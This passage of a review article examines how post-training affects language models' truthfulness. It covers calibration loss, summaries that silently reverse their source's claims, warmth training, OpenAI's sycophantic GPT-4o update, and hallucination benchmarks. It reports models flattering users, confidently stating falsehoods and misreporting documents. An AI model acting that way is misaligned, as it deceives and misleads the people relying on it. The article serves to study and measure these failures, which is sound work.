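| Model | Confident errors before | After | Wrong when confident, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
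| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

After tuning, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose 3 to 10 times, which is serious. The number of confident errors rose 10 to 35 times, but that overstates the damage because the tuned models also gave more right answers with high confidence. If someone had accepted only answers with confidence above 95%, at most 4% of them would have been wrong with the original models, and up to a quarter with the tuned ones. Two people checked 500 of the confident errors without knowing which model had made them, and judged 98.6% to be real falsehoods.

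The public Tülu 3 checkpoints, built on Llama 3.1 8B, show what each training stage contributed. Longer answers tend to have a lower average probability, but answers were about three tokens long at every stage.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

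No single stage is responsible. This also supports the explanation suggested above for GPT-4's loss of calibration, that training raises the probability of a favoured answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

Some of the paper's numbers conflict. For the same two versions of Mistral 7B, one table shows accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, while the results for each question set in another table combine to a rise from about 36% to 48%. It is therefore unclear from the paper whether post-training made the answers more or less accurate. The number of confident errors by the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B is 38 in one table, 63 in another and 23 in a third. Confident errors rise after post-training in all three tables, but how many times higher they become depends on these small starting numbers.

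Huang and colleagues also claim that changes to the parameters, rather than the chat format, explain most of the rise. To test this, they removed the chat format and gave the tuned models only the bare question:

| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question | Share of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
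| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

By this calculation, the format accounts for about half of the rise in one model and most of it in the other two. The bare prompt also lacked the two solved examples that the pretrained models had received. The tuned parameters have their own effect, but it is smaller than the paper suggests.

Users don't see these probabilities, so the results don't show that tuned models sound more certain. The results matter most for programs that filter answers by confidence and for methods that use confidence to build training labels. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that the tuned models had confidently answered wrong, the models kept giving the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. R-Tuning's entropy labels and FactTune's consistency scores would therefore rate many of these errors favorably, which is a reason to take such labels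 from a pretrained model.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem in DPO to its loss, which always falls a little further when the preferred answer pulls further ahead. Let $m$ be the difference between the two answers' scores. The push to widen it is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. Their version of DPO replaces $m$ in the loss with

$$\min(m, M), \qquad M = 3.8\,\exp\!\big(-H/\ln|\mathcal{V}|\big),$$

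where $H$ is the reference model's entropy and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once the difference reaches $M$, the pair has no further effect. If the reference model is certain, that happens when the implied chance of preferring the better answer reaches 98%. If it is completely uncertain, training stops at 80%.

After eight passes through the preference data, Mistral 7B made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the capped version, with accuracy of 43.8% and 47.6% respectively. Ordinary DPO lowered the score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, by about one point, while the capped version left it unchanged. The cap therefore reduced confident errors without lowering accuracy or the MMLU score, but almost all of the benefit came with long training. After a single pass, the capped version made only 2.4% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO.

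### Summaries that contradict their source

People often ask an assistant to summarize a document, whether or not it is accurate. A truthful summary of an inaccurate document attributes the false claims to the document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models do this when the source contradicts their own answers.

The experiment uses 940 pairs of short documents written in the style of institutional reports. The two documents in a pair differ only in their central claim, which the text presents as the conclusion of a large study. In an invented example, one document concludes that seat belts reduce deaths in car crashes and the other concludes that they increase them. A model summarises both. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, even if it adds a separate disclaimer. The "FaithGap" is the share of faithful summaries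 for claims that match what the model has learned, minus the share for claims that conflict with it.

All 22 model versions had a gap, from 3.8 percentage points for an early Tülu 3 version trained without safety data to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models summarised the agreeable documents almost perfectly, so the gap doesn't come from a general inability to summarise. The gap was close to zero on subjects where the models had no firm view, such as open scientific questions. Within a family, larger models tended to have larger gaps. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion.

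The pairing is the main strength of this design, because only the claim can explain the difference. The single score is harder to interpret, since it treats very different responses as equally bad. On documents about safety and social subjects, Claude Sonnet refused to summarise 46.6% of the time, which is visible to the reader, and reversed the claim without warning only 1.3% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after DPO did so 46.9% of the time. A reversed summary of the seat-belt document would say that the study found fewer deaths, which misreports the study even though seat belts do reduce deaths. A model that changes "confirmed" to "claims" also fails the test, although many editors would approve of the change.

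Zahraei and colleagues followed three Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models through training. In all three, the gap grew most at the DPO stage:

| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

They first suspected safety data, in which a response that passes on a dangerous claim may be ranked below one that doesn't. To test this, they repeated the Tülu 3 training on Llama 3.1 8B with and without those data. Removing them raised faithfulness on safety subjects by 7.5 points after DPO, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Safety data therefore explain part of the problem on safety subjects but little of the overall gap. The Tülu 3 reward model also scored faithful summaries higher overall, though less often on safety subjects (78.6% of pairs) than on subjective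 ones (97.4%).

In the same experiment, the average score on general benchmarks after DPO was 64.3 with safety data and 59.1 without, so the safety data caused no alignment tax here. With safety data included, the average did fall by about three points from SFT to DPO. Removing the safety data also left less data to train on, which may explain some of the difference between the two versions.

Instructing models to be faithful helped most of them but made 5 of 15 worse. Gemma 3 12B often reported a false claim and added a disclaimer when it did not have the instruction. With the instruction, it was not allowed to add its own judgment, and its faithfulness on safety and social subjects fell by 26.3 points. Changing the training data worked better. When Zahraei and colleagues made faithful summaries the preferred answers in the DPO pairs, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

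Silent reversal of claims, the most alarming result, may depend on the style of the test documents. The researchers had seven models summarise 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly, the models were unfaithful to 37 to 46% of the posts, mostly by weakening the wording. Across all the tests with these posts, they silently reversed a claim in only two of 4,592 responses. These posts had no true counterparts, so the tests can't show how much of the weakening was due to disagreement.

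Training for truthfulness could make this worse, although nobody has tested that. A checker that compares every claim with Wikipedia would penalise an accurate summary of a false document, unless it could distinguish reporting a claim from endorsing it. Developers who use such a checker as a reward therefore need separate rules for prompts that ask about a source.

### Training for warmth

An assistant can be warm without saying anything false. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested whether a model can learn warmth without losing accuracy. The training data consisted of existing answers rewritten to add empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend. The instructions required each rewrite to keep every fact, equation and quotation unchanged and to stay close to the original length.

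The models trained to be warmer became less reliable and more sycophantic. False facts in the training answers probably did not cause this if the answers were rewritten as instructed. The instructions asked for the rewritten answers to validate the user's feelings, and a model may extend this to validating the user's claims. This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with studies of preference data, which found that answers were often more likely to be preferred when they agreed with the user.

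Any further round of fine-tuning might harm a model, so a fall in accuracy after warm training doesn't show that warmth is the cause. Training the same models to be colder controls for this, because damage from fine-tuning in general would appear in both versions, not just the warm one. The same reasoning applies to other traits that developers add for users' sake, such as enthusiasm or humour. Checking that the new training answers contain no errors is not enough to show that the trait is harmless.

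### When truthfulness and helpfulness rose together

Several experiments improved both truthfulness and helpfulness, and the clearest feature they shared was a training signal that covered both. FLAME ranked answers for helpfulness as well as factual precision. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used combined rewards that counted detail as well as truth.

Giving the model or its judge access to the facts also helped, as when TruthRL's models received documents or when judges saw the simulated outcome of a purchase before rating the advice. A model that has the facts can replace a false answer with a true one instead of declining to answer.

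Helpfulness and truthfulness were easier to improve together when the starting model was weak. GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that InstructGPT's training could raise both at once. Llama 2 Chat had already been tuned as an assistant when Yang and colleagues trained it for honesty, and its helpfulness stayed level or fell slightly.

Whether truthfulness and task performance both improved can depend on which model is used for comparison. When given documents, the model trained with TruthRL gave more right answers than the starting model but fewer than a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Most experiments compare only with the starting model, so they can't separate the effect of the new reward from the effect of further training of any kind.

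## Observations of deployed models

An experimenter can change only a model's reward and keep everything else fixed, but companies rarely release models that differ only in this way. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, in its first year. Each involved new post-training and often combined many small adjustments that the company had tested separately. A new generation of models may also differ from the last in size, training data, reasoning and use of web search. If the new generation makes fewer false statements, any of these changes could be the reason.

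Outsiders can separate some of the causes of a deployed model's behavior by testing it with and without search, or at several levels of reasoning effort, but they cannot repeat its training with a different reward. The best-documented case of a reward affecting a released model is a failure. It is well documented because OpenAI withdrew the model and explained what it had changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

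OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

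OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and that the model had drifted towards supportive but disingenuous replies. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. After SFT, OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data.

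Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because this feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Studies of preference data have found the same tendency among paid raters and public voters.

A change of weights can do this even when none of the signals changes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a frank reply scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but two points lower on user feedback. If feedback makes up 20% of the combined reward, the frank reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If feedback makes up 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting odds, full optimization would make the frank reply about 55 times as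 likely as the flattering one at 20% feedback, and the flattering reply about 7 times as likely as the frank one at 40%.

Four kinds of checks failed to stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality looked good overall. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests of hallucination and deception only to track progress. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the experts who try out each model by hand, who reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company gave the users' response more weight than the experts' doubts and launched the model, which it later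 called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard here because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures. A model trained to earn those ratings should do well on that test whether or not its replies are sound. Experiments with automated fact-checkers have the same problem when one checker provides both the training reward and the final score.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's impression, and even if A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also planned to give more weight to testing by hand, list known limitations in release notes, and offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would revise its use of feedback to favour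 users' long-term satisfaction, and change its core training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

OpenAI's April update is strong evidence that post-training can make a released model more sycophantic, because the new version differed from the old one by known changes and OpenAI could compare them directly. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report in either account that it had retrained the model with one change removed at a time. The first account also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how the company shapes its models, so the April update may have increased their influence rather than introduced it. OpenAI gave no figures for factual errors, and a reply that praises a reckless plan may contain no false statement.

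### How AA-Omniscience counts abstentions

Outside testers also evaluate released models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs one of the most widely cited tests of factual knowledge, which Declan Jackson and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A language model generated the original version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without search or other tools. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

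If $C$, $I$, $P$ and $N$ are the percentages of replies with each grade, the two main measures besides accuracy ($C$) are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{I}{I+P+N}, \qquad \text{net score} = C - I.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 5 wrong therefore has a rate of 100%, while one that abstains on every question has a rate of 0%. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, ranked first by this measure on the original questions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with a rate of 1%.

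The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions has a rate of 22/32, or 69%. If it learns the answer to one of the questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71%, although the number of false statements hasn't changed.

The net score does not have this flaw. Like Wei and colleagues' reward, it gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

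### Two rankings of the same models

Which model looks best depends on the measure. The table gives results per hundred questions for five models. The first three were tested on the original version in late 2025. The last two were tested on v1.1, and their results were current in early November 2026. The published figures omit some columns, but the missing values can be calculated from the definitions above. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of $(54 + 11)/1.11$, or about 59%.

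| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | about 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from *AA-Omniscience*, those for Gemini 3 Pro from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and those for the last two models from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

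Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the current test, about 9 points above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But Claude also had a much higher hallucination rate, 69% against Carbon's 11%. Each model was asked 3,000 questions once, which gives accuracy a standard error of under one point, so chance does not explain why the two measures rank the models differently. Claude attempted at least 90% of the questions. Carbon attempted far fewer, but more than 90% of its full answers were correct.

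For every hundred questions, Claude gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Claude is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 times the benefit of a right one. That may be true for someone who is collecting ideas and will check each of them, but it is unlikely to be true for a nurse looking up a dose. The net score weights harm and benefit equally, so Carbon leads by 8 points.

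None of these metrics measures over-refusal. Carbon gave a partial answer or no answer to 37% of questions, and it may have been able to answer some of them fully.

Artificial Analysis penalises wrong answers in its Intelligence Index, a headline ranking on which developers compete, much as Kalai and colleagues recommended. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. At Carbon's present figures, answering one more question would raise its score on average only if the answer had more than a roughly 58% chance of being right. The formula works badly for a model with Claude's figures. Replacing abstentions with right answers on 1% of the questions would barely change its score, because accuracy would rise by one point and the hallucination rate by about two.

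### A figure of 4.2%

The trade press article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) credits its figure to Artificial Analysis. But Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11% and a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. Voss most likely attributed Argon's figure to Carbon, though Artificial Analysis may instead have revised Carbon's rate, since Voss cites an update of 7 November, a few days after the 11% listing.

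The article also illustrates a common misreading. Voss writes that Grok 4.2 "hallucinated on roughly 22%" of a set of questions, a figure from Stanford's AI Index that draws on AA-Omniscience. If 22% is the benchmark's hallucination rate, it is a percentage of only the questions Grok did not answer correctly, so Grok got a smaller share of all questions wrong. Carbon's 11% likewise corresponds to about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions.

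Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. The increase is weak evidence about whether models have become more or less truthful, because the count also depends on how many lawyers use AI and how often someone checks their citations.

### Longer conversations, with and without search

AA-Omniscience tests models on isolated questions, without any help. *HalluHard* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. It has 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and each starts a three-turn conversation. Over several turns, a model can build on its earlier mistakes, which single-question tests cannot detect.

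The benchmark counts a claim as a hallucination if its reference is not valid or if the reference's content does not support what the model wrote. A true claim with an invented citation therefore fails, but a false claim could pass if a real source supports it. GopherCite made an error of this second kind when it quoted Red Bull's slogan as evidence.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in the best configuration tested in early 2026, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The test questions are meant to be hard, so these rates do not describe everyday requests, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so access to search roughly halved the rate without any change in training. A gap of this size between a product that searches the web and one that doesn't may therefore have nothing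 to do with fine-tuning.

*HalluHard* also found that model capacity, a reply's position in the conversation, the amount of reasoning and the type of data all significantly affected hallucination rates. Anyone comparing two released products would have to match them on all of these factors before attributing the remaining difference to differences in fine-tuning.

### A developer's own figures

Developers also publish factual accuracy scores for their models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported results for 15 leading models on its FACTS benchmarks, which separately test answers from memory, answers found with a search tool, answers based on a supplied document, and answers to questions about images. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%. Its error rate was lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 35% on the questions answered from memory and by 55% on those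 answered with search.

These reductions are relative. If the older model had missed 40 of 100 questions when answering from memory, the newer one would miss 26. The larger gain with search suggests that Gemini 3 Pro had improved at finding or using information as well as at answering from memory. Better retrieval, a larger model, newer pretraining data and different post-training could all have contributed, but comparing the two finished models cannot show how much each one did.

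Within a few weeks, Gemini 3 Pro led Google's FACTS ranking and had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience. These results are compatible because the FACTS score is an overall accuracy, which does not distinguish a false answer from an admission of ignorance. The model knew more than its competitors, but it nearly always guessed when it did not know the answer. The Decoder attributed the model's lead in net score mainly to its high accuracy.

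### What changed between generations

A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers and had a net score of 54, up from the earlier model's 13. The two models were tested on different versions of the test, so their scores are not strictly comparable. But the improvement is probably real, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version. Right answers rose only from 54 to 59 per hundred, while wrong answers fell from 41 to 5. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer, as it did in the experiments that rewarded abstention. Google may have trained Carbon with a reward of that kind, but a filter that withholds doubtful answers after the model has written them could produce the same scores.

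OpenAI's models also came to hallucinate less. In September 2026, on the original test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported no loss of accuracy. If two models are equally accurate, their wrong answers are proportional to their hallucination rates, so Astra gave about 45% fewer wrong answers. This is better than the result of most of the abstention experiments, which usually lost some right answers compared with a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. But Astra and Sol are different models, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra abstains more because of a new reward or because it is better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

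Size alone does not explain the differences in hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* grouped Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model, with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, because both had lower accuracy and a low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, which is smaller than either, has a rate of 1%. Low rates in models of such different sizes suggest that how readily a model abstains depends heavily on its training, although the models also differ in developer and training data.

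Reasoning effort is easier to isolate, because a tester can change it without changing the model. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy at 68% at maximum effort and 67% at the next level down, a gap that chance could explain. The paper that introduced the benchmark listed GPT-5 at high effort and at minimal effort as separate entries, and named the minimal version as an example of high knowledge with low reliability. GPT-5 still had a hallucination rate of 81% at high effort, so extra reasoning alone was not enough to make it reliably decline questions it couldn't answer.

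Contamination could distort later comparisons, as it has for TruthfulQA. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 original questions it had published and released a new public sample. When v1.1 appeared in October 2026, the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by only 0.2 points on average. Developers had not yet had time to train on the new public questions, so these figures serve mainly as a baseline. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on them.
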